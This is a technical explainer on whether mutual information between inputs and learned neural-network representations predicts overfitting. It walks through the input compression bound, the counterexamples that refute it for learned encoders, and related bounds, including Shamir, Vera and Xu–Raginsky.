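# Mutual information between inputs and learned representations as a predictor of overfitting

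## Mutual information, learned representations and the generalisation gap

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a stack of layers to produce a prediction, such as the name of the animal shown. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much information the representation contains about the input. Since 2015, a number of researchers have argued that a representation with few bits of information about the input limits how much the network can overfit, meaning do well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

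Testing the idea requires a precise definition of "the bits a representation keeps about the input", because different readings of the phrase can give very different numbers for the same network.

### The generalisation gap

Write X for the input, Y for its correct label and S for the training set, a list of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) drawn independently from one distribution. Training on S yields a network f. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction; the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, define the generalisation gap as

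Δ(S) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The first term, the population risk, is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The second, the empirical risk, is the average loss on the training examples. Practitioners don't know the distribution, so they estimate the population risk on test examples held out of training. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 9% of its test images has a gap of about 0.08.

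Overfitting means a large generalisation gap, so the training score overstates how well the network will do on new data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, write the expected loss on new data as the sum of the expected training loss and the expected gap. A quantity that predicts the gap therefore predicts only one of the two terms in the loss on new data. A network that answers "cat" for every picture is useless, but its gap is near zero because it is wrong about as often on new pictures as on training pictures.

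To speak of a representation one has to choose where to cut the network. Kawaguchi and colleagues split f into an encoder φ, the layers up to the cut, and a decoder g, the layers after it, so that f(x) = g(φ(x)). The representation is T = φ(X). Any layer will do for the cut. (Many papers write Z or U where T stands here.)

### Entropy, mutual information and two small cases

The entropy of a discrete variable T is

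H(T) = Σₜ p(t) log₂(1/p(t)),

the average number of bits needed to describe its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, eight equally likely values have 3 bits, and a variable that never changes has none. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average number of bits still needed to describe X once T is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing T makes:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X).

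Mutual information is symmetric, and it equals zero exactly when X and T are independent. It also stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of either variable, which Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) list among its attractions in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. This invariance will cause problems later, because mutual information depends on which inputs remain distinguishable in T but not on how far apart their representations are.

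If an encoder sorts eight equally likely inputs X into four groups of two, and the representation T is the group, then identifying the input takes 3 bits before seeing T and 1 bit afterwards. So I(X;T) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and 2² = 4 is the number of groups. More generally, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, interpret 2 to the power I(X;T) as the effective number of cells, on average, into which a representation divides its inputs.

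Noise can reduce the information a representation gives about its input. Let X be a fair coin flip and let T be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) gives the formula I(X;T) = 1 − h₂(q), where q is the probability that T differs from X and h₂(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For q = 0.1, h₂(q) is about 0.47, so T gives about 0.53 bits about X. A copy that was right only half the time would give no information about X.

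In the noisy case T has a full bit of entropy, of which only 0.53 concerns X; the rest describes the noise. In the grouping case there is no noise, so H(T|X) = 0 and the mutual information is the whole entropy of T:

I(X;T) = H(T) for a deterministic map to discrete values.

Most networks in use are deterministic after training, so when T is discrete, their I(X;T) equals the entropy of T.

### What a layer can lose, and what it may keep

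For fixed weights, T depends on the label Y only through the input X, because the encoder receives only X. Y, X and T therefore form a Markov chain, so I(Y;T|X) = 0. The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is the number of bits that B gives about A to somebody who already knows C.

The data processing inequality follows in two lines. Information adds up in whatever order one learns things, so the information that X and T together give about Y equals I(Y;X) + I(Y;T|X), and it also equals I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T). The term I(Y;T|X) is zero and I(Y;X|T) cannot be negative, hence

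I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

No processing of the input can add information about the label. The same argument runs from layer to layer. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the successive representations, then

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

and I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) ≥ … as well. The inequalities allow equality throughout, though. They rule out gains and leave open whether a given network loses anything.

Applying the same addition rule to the information that T gives about X and Y together produces the split

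I(X;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y).

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) follows Federici and colleagues (2020) in calling the first part predictive information and the second superfluous information. Superfluous information is what T reveals about the input beyond its label, such as which particular cat is in the picture. Suppose four of the eight inputs above are cats and four are dogs. Five encoders then compare as follows, in bits.

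| What the encoder merges | I(X;T) | Predictive | Superfluous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything into one value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All cats together, all dogs together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs of the same species | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs of one cat and one dog | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The third and fourth encoders both keep 2 bits of information about the input, but one allows perfect classification and the other allows none. I(X;T) alone therefore does not determine how useful a representation is, and I(Y;T) is also needed.

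### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues put the pair into one objective in 1999. They were after a definition of "relevant" information, and speech was their leading example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it holds everything about the words. What counts as relevant in the wave depends on a second variable, here the words, and they proposed choosing a possibly random encoder that minimises

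I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The parameter β sets how much weight relevance gets. At β = 0 the best encoder maps every input to a single point, and as β grows without limit the best encoder becomes arbitrarily detailed. With β = 2, the five encoders in the table score 0, −1, 0, 2 and 1 from top to bottom. No encoder, random or deterministic, can beat sorting by species at this β. At any β below 1 the best encoder is the constant one, which keeps no information about the label.

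Goldfeld and Polyanskiy minimise I(X;T) while keeping I(Y;T) at or above a chosen level. They trace this constrained problem to work on common information by Witsenhausen and Wyner in 1975. Papers differ in which term β multiplies. Zaidi and colleagues maximise I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), so a larger β means more compression.

The 1999 formulation does not involve learning from examples. Tishby and colleagues assume access to the joint distribution of X and Y, and in a footnote they set aside the problem of getting a good enough sample of it. With a known distribution there is no training set, and therefore no generalisation gap or overfitting.

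### True values, empirical values and information in the weights

The mutual information I(X;T) depends on which distribution of inputs is used to compute it. The true value uses the distribution that generates the data, but someone training a network has only a sample from it. The empirical value instead gives each of the n training inputs probability 1/n. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe this substitution as customary outside synthetic problems. The substitution caps the entropy of X, and therefore I(X;T), at log₂ n bits, or about 15.6 bits for 50,000 training images.

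The true and empirical values of mutual information can differ greatly. For example, if an encoder maps each of 2²⁰ equally likely inputs to its own representation, the true I(X;T) is 20 bits, but the empirical value on a training set of 1,024 distinct inputs is 10 bits. If a fair coin flip also sets the label each time an input appears, the true I(T;Y) is zero. The empirical value is still about 1 bit, because each representation occurs with exactly one label in the sample, so T appears to determine Y. This is overfitting, since the relation between T and Y holds perfectly in the sample but does not exist outside it.

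A third quantity, weight information or I(S;W), is the number of bits that the learned weights W carry about the whole training set S. I(X;T) concerns how representations vary with the input to a fixed trained network, whereas I(S;W) concerns how the learned weights vary with the training set. Xu and Raginsky use I(S;W) to bound the generalisation gap. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) remark in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that research on weights and research on representations have developed separately, so it is unclear whether they concern one kind of compression or two.

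### The claim of 2015

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, brought the bottleneck to deep networks and tied it to generalisation. They treated the layers as a Markov chain and asked how far the empirical information at each layer can be trusted. For that they took over results that Shamir and colleagues had published in 2010. If T can take K different values, the true and the empirical I(T;Y) differ by at most a term of order

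K·|Y| / √n,

where |Y| is the number of classes. The number of possible inputs does not appear, only the number of representations. In the coin-flip example above, K is 2²⁰, there are two classes and √n is 32, so the term comes to about 65,000 before constants. Two classes allow at most 1 bit of information, which makes the guarantee empty. An encoder with four groups would bring the term down to 0.25.

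Tishby and Zaslavsky then brought in mutual information by replacing K with 2 to the power I(X;T). They argued that a representation's effective description length measures its complexity better than a raw count of values does. With this change, each additional bit about the input doubles the error term, and keeping the term constant requires four times as many training examples. The raw input has more information about Y than any hidden layer does, but by this measure it is far too complex to support a guarantee. They concluded that "[c]ompression is thus necessary for generalization." On this view, the hidden layers must discard information about the input until the worst-case error becomes tolerable.

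The word "necessary" is stronger than the argument justifies. The error term is an upper bound, so when it is low the sample can be trusted, but when it is high the true discrepancy may still be small, and an uncompressed network may still generalise well. The argument supports only the claim that compression would be sufficient for a guarantee, provided that K can be replaced by 2 to the power I(X;T), which Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed as an interpretation without proving it. Kawaguchi and colleagues, who proved related bounds in 2023, describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to control the gap and state that it is not a necessary one. Tishby and Zaslavsky also use "generalization gap" to mean the information about Y that a network failed to capture compared with the best attainable from n examples, rather than the difference between test loss and training loss.

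Their paper set off two lines of work. One tried to turn the heuristic into a theorem about the generalisation gap, the input compression bound, in which 2 to the power I(X;T) is again divided by n. The other looked for compression in real networks during training and was soon disputed. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) surveys the evidence, which includes networks that generalise well without clear compression and networks that compress but generalise poorly. Both lines inherited the assumption, which Yang and colleagues state explicitly, that the encoder is fixed independently of the sample.

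## The bound for a representation fixed before training

If the encoder is fixed before the training set is drawn, training can choose only the decoder. The decoder's input is T alone, so two inputs with the same T get the same prediction. This limits how many classifiers training can produce, and the bound comes from counting them.

### Counting the decoders

Suppose T takes K different values and there are two labels. A decoder then assigns one label to each value of T, so there are only 2^K possible decoders, however wide or deep the decoder network is. For example, if an encoder sorts eight animals into four groups, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the groups, compared with 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the animals individually.

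Take a single table, picked without looking at the data. Its training loss is an average of n independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

P(|training loss − expected loss| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Training picks its table after looking at the data, though, and favours tables that happen to suit the sample. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of the 2^K tables is off by ε or more is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, 2^K · 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting the sum equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

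gap ≤ √[(K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all the tables at once and therefore for the one that training picks. With C classes in place of two, ln 2 becomes ln C. The derivation assumes nothing about the distribution of T beyond its number of values.

Mutual information enters when one replaces K with 2^I(X;T). The reasoning treats the input as if it had about 2^H(X) equally likely values. Each value of T collects about 2^H(X|T) of them, and dividing leaves 2^H(X) / 2^H(X|T) = 2^I(X;T) values of T. There are then about 2^(2^I(X;T)) labellings, and the result is the input compression bound:

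gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n].

The formula omits the factor ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which makes it slightly looser and does no harm.

*Bounding generalization error with input compression* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2022) traces the bound to lectures that Naftali Tishby gave in 2017. Weng (2017) wrote up the steps from one of them. In the abstract of his 2018 summer-school lecture, *Information Theory of Deep Learning*, Tishby promised to prove the bound. The written proof is in *Representation Compression and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2019 manuscript by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Tishby, which is reprinted as a chapter of Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Kawaguchi and colleagues, who propose a bound without the exponential, call the earlier bound a conjecture with an incomplete proof.

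The bound was attractive because it does not include the size of the network. Classical bounds have the same form, but they count the functions that an architecture can compute, and that number grows with the number of parameters. They therefore predict that larger networks overfit more, but in practice larger networks often generalise better. According to Galloway and colleagues, the classical count treats all inputs as distinct and all labellings as equally plausible, although classification depends on similarity between inputs. Counting the clusters that a network distinguishes takes this similarity into account.

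### What it gives for 50,000 examples

The table below sets n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the actual gap in a hard case where T takes 2^I(X;T) equally likely values, every label is a fair coin flip, and the decoder predicts for each value of T whichever label was more frequent in training. Its error on new data is always 0.5, so any training error below 0.5 is overfitting.

| I(X;T) in bits | Values of T | Training examples per value | Input compression bound | Gap with coin-flip labels |
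|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.42 |

The bound reaches 1 when 2^I(X;T) is about 2n, which here means 16.6 bits. At 17 bits it is vacuous, and restoring the factor ln 2 would only lower it to 0.95. For tasks with two classes, Galloway and colleagues call for a bound below 0.5, since guessing already gets half the answers right. This lowers the limit to 14.6 bits.

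Because the bound contains the ratio 2^I(X;T)/n, adding one bit to the representation loosens it as much as halving the training set. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 takes about 51,000 examples at 10 bits, 103,000 at 11 bits and 52 million at 20 bits. Shwartz-Ziv calls it striking that compressing by M bits has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by 2^M. The review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) repeats the rule that each bit of compression is equivalent to doubling the data.

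When the values of T are equally likely, the bound is within a factor of two of the gap that coin-flip labels produce, for representations of up to 15 bits. No bound that covers all labellings can be smaller than that gap. Easier labels produce less overfitting. If T determined the label, the 10-bit decoder would have almost no gap, because each value would appear about 49 times in the training data.

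### Entropy does not count values

The argument so far depends on treating 2^I(X;T) as the number of values T can take. A variable with K values has entropy at most log₂ K, with equality only when all values are equally likely. So 2^H(T) never exceeds the number of values and can be much smaller.

The count fails when the encoder is noisy. Let T be a number between one and a billion, drawn at random, independently of X, and let the labels be coin flips again. Then I(X;T) is zero, and the bound for 50,000 examples is 0.007. But a decoder that memorises the label paired with each number gets a training loss of about 0 on those draws and an error of 0.5 on new ones. The 2019 manuscript allows noisy encoders, but the relevant entropy for them is H(T), which is 30 bits here. For a deterministic encoder, H(T) equals I(X;T), and the rest of this section covers only that case.

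The manuscript justifies the count with the asymptotic equipartition property. For a string of L independent draws from a source with an entropy of h bits per draw, nearly all the probability settles on about 2^(Lh) strings as L grows. These strings form the typical set, and each has a probability near 2^(−Lh). An image might seem to qualify because it consists of many patches. The theorem accordingly assumes that the input has very many components, that each depends directly on only a few neighbours, and that the dimension is large enough for the typical-set approximation to hold.

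*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) explains why this fails for single inputs. The property holds as L goes to infinity, but the entropy Lh then also goes to infinity, which makes the bound vacuous. For the bound to be useful, the entropy has to stay below roughly log n, which they estimate at 30 bits for almost all datasets in use. If 30 bits are split among more and more components, each has less entropy, and the total doesn't concentrate.

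The paper's example is a string of 2³⁰ independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 2⁻³⁰. Its entropy is about 31 bits, or 22 nats, which is the figure the paper gives. A typical string, meaning one whose probability is close to 2⁻³¹, contains exactly one 1. But the probability of exactly one 1 is only 0.37. The probability of none is also 0.37, and the probability of more than one is 0.26. There are 2³⁰ strings with a single 1 and about 2⁵⁹ with two, so covering 90% of the probability takes nearly 2⁵⁹ strings, rather than the 2³¹ expected from the entropy.

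### The proved version

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also proved a bound that needs no typicality. Let X be discrete with finite entropy H(X), and let there be two labels. For every learning algorithm, the gap stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

(2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

When the encoder is fixed, T replaces X in the bound. Unlike the heuristic formula, this bound has a division by ε inside the exponent.

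The proof keeps the probable inputs and writes off the rest:

1. Call an input rare if its probability is below 2^(−6H/ε). There can be at most 2^(6H/ε) inputs that are not rare, since their probabilities add up to at most 1.
2. The quantity log₂(1/p(X)) is never negative, and its average is the entropy H. Markov's inequality holds that such a quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Taking c = 6/ε, the rare inputs together have probability at most ε/6.
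3. Replace the learned classifier with a surrogate that gives the same answers on the probable inputs and always answers 0 on the rare ones. On new data the losses of the classifier and the surrogate differ by at most ε/6. On the training set they differ by no more than the share of rare inputs in it, and by Hoeffding's inequality that share is unlikely to exceed ε/3.
4. There are at most 2^(2^(6H/ε)) surrogates. The union bound over these keeps the surrogate's own gap below ε/3 once n is large enough. The pieces add up to less than ε.

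The statement drops constant factors, which hardly matter beside an exponent of this size.

The 1/ε comes from Markov's inequality in the second step. H bits suffice to describe X on average, over many values, but a guarantee on the gap also has to cover the inputs whose descriptions are much longer than average. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues checked whether splitting X into many independent parts would sharpen the inequality. In the limit of infinitely many parts, the probability bound improves from ε to 1 − e^(−ε), which for ε = 0.01 is a change from 0.01 to 0.00995.

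For one bit of entropy and a gap of 0.1, the heuristic formula requires fewer than 300 examples, while the proved one requires about 10²⁰. At n = 50,000, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most about 0.45 for a one-bit representation and 0.8 for two bits, and it is vacuous for three. At ε = 0.1, each extra bit multiplies the number of examples the theorem requires by 2⁶⁰, rather than doubling it, as in the heuristic formula.

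### One common input and 2⁹² rare ones

Such numbers usually point to a wasteful proof, but Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a distribution that nearly attains them. One input has probability 1 − ε, and M rare inputs share the remaining ε equally. Take ε = 0.01 and an entropy of 1 bit. The common input accounts for about 0.01 bits. The other 0.99 bits must come from inputs that turn up only once in a hundred draws, so identifying one of them has to take nearly 99 bits. In general

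M = 2^((H − h₂(ε))/ε),

with h₂ the entropy of a biased coin, as before. The formula gives about 2⁹² rare inputs for these values (the paper prints 2⁹⁴).

If the labels of the rare inputs can be anything, a learner can guarantee an error below half a percent only after seeing about half of those inputs. Each example reveals at most one new input, so this takes at least 2⁹¹ examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give 2^((H−1)/ε) as the number of examples required in general, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for H = 2 bits and ε = 0.01. Their lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of 6 in the exponent, but no proof can remove the 1/ε from it.

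The gap in this example cannot exceed 1%, however, because 99% of the probability is on an input that every learner has seen. The example is therefore not a problem for anyone who accepts a 2% gap, but it does show that low entropy alone cannot guarantee very high accuracy.

The input compression bound can fail at ordinary sample sizes when T has a heavy tail of rare values. Let X be one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely inputs, so that every input is typical in the strictest sense. A fixed encoder sends 79% of them to a single value of T and divides the other 21% evenly among 2²⁰ values. Then I(X;T) = H(T) = 4.9 bits. Now fit a lookup table to 50,000 examples with coin-flip labels. About 10,500 examples land on the rare values, almost all of them alone there, so the table reproduces nearly all of their labels. On new data it gets about half of the rare cases wrong. The gap between training and test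 error is about 0.10, while the bound puts it below 0.019 with 95% confidence. The bound estimates the number of values of T as 2^H(X) / 2^H(X|T), which is about 31 here, although there are over a million. The estimate is too low because it averages over cells of very unequal size.

The input compression bound is therefore correct for a deterministic encoder with T spread evenly, but it is false as a general statement about I(X;T), even when the encoder is fixed before training. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest that a loose bound can still be used to compare two problems that differ only in entropy, provided it is equally loose for both. This is a strong condition, because an encoder with 30 equally likely values also keeps 4.9 bits, yet the same lookup table on the same coin-flip labels would then have a gap of 0.01, a tenth as large.

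### Using the whole shape of the distribution

Since Shannon entropy is too coarse, a natural repair is to use more of the distribution. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, did this with Rényi entropy, a family of entropies with an order α that sets how much weight rare values get. Order 1 is Shannon entropy, and order 0 is the logarithm of the number of possible values. Their bound covers any bounded loss and any deterministic learning algorithm that ignores the order of the examples. For a loss between 0 and 1 it is of order √(κ ln n / n), where

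κ = min over α in [0, 1] of Σ_z (n·Q(z))^α

and Q(z) is the probability of the data point z. They state κ through the Rényi entropy H_α of Q, as n^α exp((1−α)H_α), which comes to the same sum. With a fixed encoder the data points are the pairs (T, Y).

The term n·Q(z) is the expected number of times z appears in the training set. At α = 0 each possible value counts as one, which gives K again. At α = 1 the sum is n and the bound is vacuous, so Shannon entropy alone gives no useful bound here either. Orders between 0 and 1 discount rare values, so at α = ½ a value expected to appear 0.01 times counts as 0.1.

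How fast the bound shrinks depends on the tail of the distribution. If the probabilities fall off exponentially, the bound shrinks as ln n / √n. If the jth most probable value has probability proportional to j^(−γ), as with words in natural language, the bound shrinks as ln n / n^((γ−1)/2γ). For γ = 2 this is n^(−1/4), ignoring the logarithm, so halving the bound takes 16 times the data instead of the usual 4.

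This generality makes the bound looser. For 1,024 equally likely values of T that determine the label, with n = 50,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the full formula gives 0.73, while the simple count gives 0.10. Suzuki and Wang show that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs an amount of data proportional to the exponential of the entropy. For any algorithm with n examples and two labels, there is a distribution with exp(H_α) = 2n for every α on which the expected error is at least 1/4. It is the uniform distribution on 2n inputs, at least half of which the learner hasn't seen.

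The bound is hard to use on a real network. Suzuki and Wang point out that reliably estimating the Rényi entropy takes far more data than there are possible values, which is at least as much data as learning itself needs. Their proof also does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most networks, because that method is non-deterministic.

### Encoders that really are fixed

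The counting argument requires an encoder that doesn't depend on the n examples. Hand-designed features meet this condition, and so does an encoder trained on other data and then frozen, if only the classifier on top of it learns from the new examples. Given the frozen encoder, the new examples are independent draws, so the union bound over decoders still holds. Picking the best of 1,000 frozen encoders by their results on the new examples multiplies the number of encoder-decoder pairs in the union bound by 1,000, which adds only ln 1000 ≈ 7 to K ln 2 in the numerator.

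The guarantee fails if the encoder is trained on the same examples. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest that learning the features without labels might avoid this problem, but they leave the analysis to future work.

The 2^I(X;T) formula is still used for encoders of this kind. *The Inductive Bottleneck* (Awadhiya, 2025) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on three image collections without labels. It states that the theoretical bound on the generalization gap scales as √(2^I(T;X) / M), where M is the number of training samples, but gives no proof or reference. The fixed-encoder argument doesn't apply because the encoders were trained on the data under study.

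Awadhiya then replaces 2^I(T;X) with an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary, arguing that I(T;X) is proportional to it. But that proportionality would make 2^I(T;X) grow exponentially with the dimension. On one of the collections, the effective dimension fell to 30.5% of 384, or about 117. At one bit per dimension, the numerator would be 2¹¹⁷ instead of 117.

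## Why the bound fails when the representation is learned from the same data

The input compression bound uses a union bound over the 2^K possible decoders for a fixed encoder. In a neural network, however, training adjusts every layer, so the same n examples shape both the encoder and the decoder. Training therefore picks the classifier from a far larger set, and the union bound has to cover all of it.

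### An encoder that stores the labels

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues refute the bound for learned encoders with a simple counterexample. Their encoder maps each training input to its training label, and the decoder only has to copy this representation, T.

Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ equally likely inputs, every label is a fair coin flip, and n is 50,000. Almost certainly no input appears twice. Let the encoder output 0 for every input outside the training set. The training error is then 0, because T is the label. On new data the network always answers 0 and is wrong half the time, so the gap is 0.5. But T has only two values, so I(X;T) cannot exceed 1 bit. With I(X;T) = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives

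√[(2 + ln 40) / 100,000] ≈ 0.0075,

which is 66 times too small.

A correct count must include the encoders. If there are N possible inputs, there are 2^N ways to assign each of them a 0 or a 1, so K ln 2 in the numerator becomes N ln 2. The resulting bound, √(N ln 2 / 2n), falls below 0.5 only if N is less than about 0.72n, which requires more training examples than possible inputs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues make the same point using classical learning theory, noting that unrestricted encoders with two output values can fit any labelling of any set of distinct examples.

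This can also happen when the labels are not random. In the original example, the input determines the label, and the two classes are equally common. One encoder could learn the true rule, while another could store the training labels and assign arbitrary bits to all other inputs. Both would have an I(X;T) of 1 bit, on the training set and on the true distribution, and both would score −1 on the empirical information bottleneck objective with β = 2, which is the lowest possible score. But only the second would have a generalisation gap, of about 0.5. Minimising the objective on the training data therefore does not favour the encoder that generalises.

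The formula fails for ordinary networks as well as for lookup tables. If T is the class a network predicts and there are ten classes, I(X;T) is at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. For 50,000 examples, the ten-class version of the formula then puts the gap at no more than 0.016, whatever the architecture or training procedure. This would rule out ten-class networks with 1% training error and 9% test error, but such networks exist.

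### Two earlier bounds that do cover learned encoders

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, studied the effect of computing the bottleneck objective from observed frequencies. Their theorems bound the difference between the true and empirical I(T;Y), rather than a gap in loss. In a typical application, X is a word, Y is the topic of the document it comes from, and T is a cluster of words.

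For a T chosen before the sample, the difference is at most

(3|T| + 2) ln n · √ln(4/δ) / √(2n) + ((|Y| + 1)(|T| + 1) − 4) / n,

where |T| and |Y| are the numbers of possible values. With two values of T, two classes, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.57 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while a two-class label has at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information to give.

When the sample also determines T, Shamir and colleagues obtain a leading term of order

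√(|T|·|X|) · ln n / √n.

This term also grows with |X|, the number of possible inputs. If T has two values and the constant in front is 1, the term exceeds 0.69 nats once there are more than about 100 possible inputs. The error term in Tishby and Zaslavsky's 2015 argument does not include |X|, so it resembles the guarantee for a T chosen in advance, but they applied it to trained layers.

Shamir and colleagues also prove a finer bound that depends on how much the probability of each value of T varies across inputs. This bound is zero if T is independent of X. For the label-storing encoder, which sends about 25,000 inputs to 1 and all the others to 0, the bound is 4/e ≈ 1.47 nats unless the theorem's unspecified constant is below about 0.07. The actual difference is 0.69 nats, because T determines the label in the sample and gives almost no information about it elsewhere. The finer bound is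 therefore correct but vacuous, even though T has only two values.

A further theorem from 2010, which Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues restate, brings in the mutual information directly. Its leading term is

C · √(ln(1/δ) · I(X;T)) · ln n / √n,

with C greater than 1/p(x_min), where p(x_min) is the probability of the rarest input. The mutual information stands under a square root instead of in an exponent, so each extra bit costs much less than in the input compression bound. The constant is the problem.

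Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, proved a bound of the same shape for an actual generalisation gap. Their loss is the cross-entropy, the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With probability at least 1 − δ, every encoder and decoder in the class under study satisfies

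gap ≤ A √Î(X;T) · ln n / √n + (C + BΛ) / √n + O(ln n / n).

Here Î(X;T) is the empirical mutual information, which one can compute from the training inputs and the encoder. The constants are

- A = √2 · B · (1 + 1/√|X|) / p(x_min)
- B = 1 + √ln((|Y| + 4)/δ)
- C = 2|T|/e + B √|Y| · ln(|T| / p(y_min)).

Λ compares the decoder's losses with those of the decoder computed from the training frequencies, and it is zero when the two agree. The theorem assumes finitely many inputs, each with a minimum probability.

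The bound holds for all encoders at once, so it covers a learned encoder, but this generality makes it very loose. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, two labels, one bit of mutual information and 50,000 examples, each input appears about 50 times, yet the first term of the bound alone is about 187 nats. By comparison, a network that gives both labels even odds has a loss of 0.69 nats. Reducing the first term to 0.1 nats would take about 1.2 trillion examples, or more than a billion for each input.

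Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues explain why constants like these appear. On average it takes 1/p(x_min) draws to see the rarest input once, so seeing every input takes at most |X|/p(x_min) draws on average. That number is no larger than C² in their notation. Ignoring logarithms of n, a guarantee of accuracy ε requires

n > C² · ln(1/δ) · Î(X;T) / ε².

A sample of this size should therefore contain even the rarest input many times. A better proof might reduce the numbers, but they think the sample would still have to include almost all inputs. Their argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out guarantees about unseen inputs when nothing restricts the function being learned. An encoder limited to one bit of mutual information can still produce any labelling of the inputs.

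The dependence on 1/p(x_min), where p(x_min) is the probability of the least likely input, is less of an obstacle for words, since a large body of text repeats most of its vocabulary, but it is prohibitive for images. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and if all of them can occur, 1/p(x_min) is at least that large.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also report an earlier criticism, made by Rodríguez Gálvez in 2019, about the number of values T can take. The bound of Vera and colleagues includes the term 2|T|/(e√n), which stays the same however small the mutual information is. At n = 50,000, this term exceeds 0.69 nats when T has 211 values, and it is about 14 million for a layer of 32 on-off units, which has 2³² values. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizable Information Bottleneck*, cite the same work and conclude that the constant dominates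 the bound for image classifiers and makes the compression term negligible. The bound also fails for the label-storing encoder, but there |T| is only 2 and the failure comes from 1/p(x_min).

Vera and colleagues' intuition for why the mutual information should matter is that an encoder can fit more patterns if it gives more of the training inputs distinct representations. This is right about the decoder, which can give different outputs only for inputs with different representations. But the label-storing encoder gives all training inputs with the same label the same representation and still fits random labels perfectly, because the fitting happens in the encoder.

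### Counting what the weights have learned

The labels that the encoder memorised must be somewhere, and they are in its weights. The bound that Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 uses this quantity, the weight information I(S;W):

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n).

The expectation is over training sets and any randomness in training, and the information is in nats. The bound requires the loss to have tails around its mean no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with σ = ½, which simplifies the bound to √(I(S;W) / (2n)).

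The proof compares two situations. Let f(S,W) be the average loss of weights W on a set S of n examples. If W was trained on S, the expected value of f is the expected training loss. If W was trained on another, independent set, the expected value of f is the expected loss on new data. The expected gap D is the difference between the two. I(S;W) measures how far the pair (S,W) is from being independent, and a standard inequality then gives, for every number λ,

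I(S;W) ≥ λ|D| − λ²σ² / 2n.

The right-hand side is largest at λ = n|D|/σ², where it equals nD²/2σ², and solving for |D| gives the bound. The proof covers the whole network at once, so the encoder may depend on S in any way.

For the label-storing network, anyone with the weights and the 50,000 training inputs can recover all the labels. The labels are independent coin flips, so the weights contain at least n bits of information about S, or n ln 2 nats. The bound is therefore at least √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59, which is above the true gap of 0.5.

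The real value is larger, because the weights also reveal inputs. A network that outputs 1 for exactly the training inputs with label 1 reveals which roughly 25,000 of the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs those are. Specifying them takes about 670,000 bits, which makes the bound about 2.2. The bound still holds but is vacuous, because the gap in this loss cannot exceed 1.

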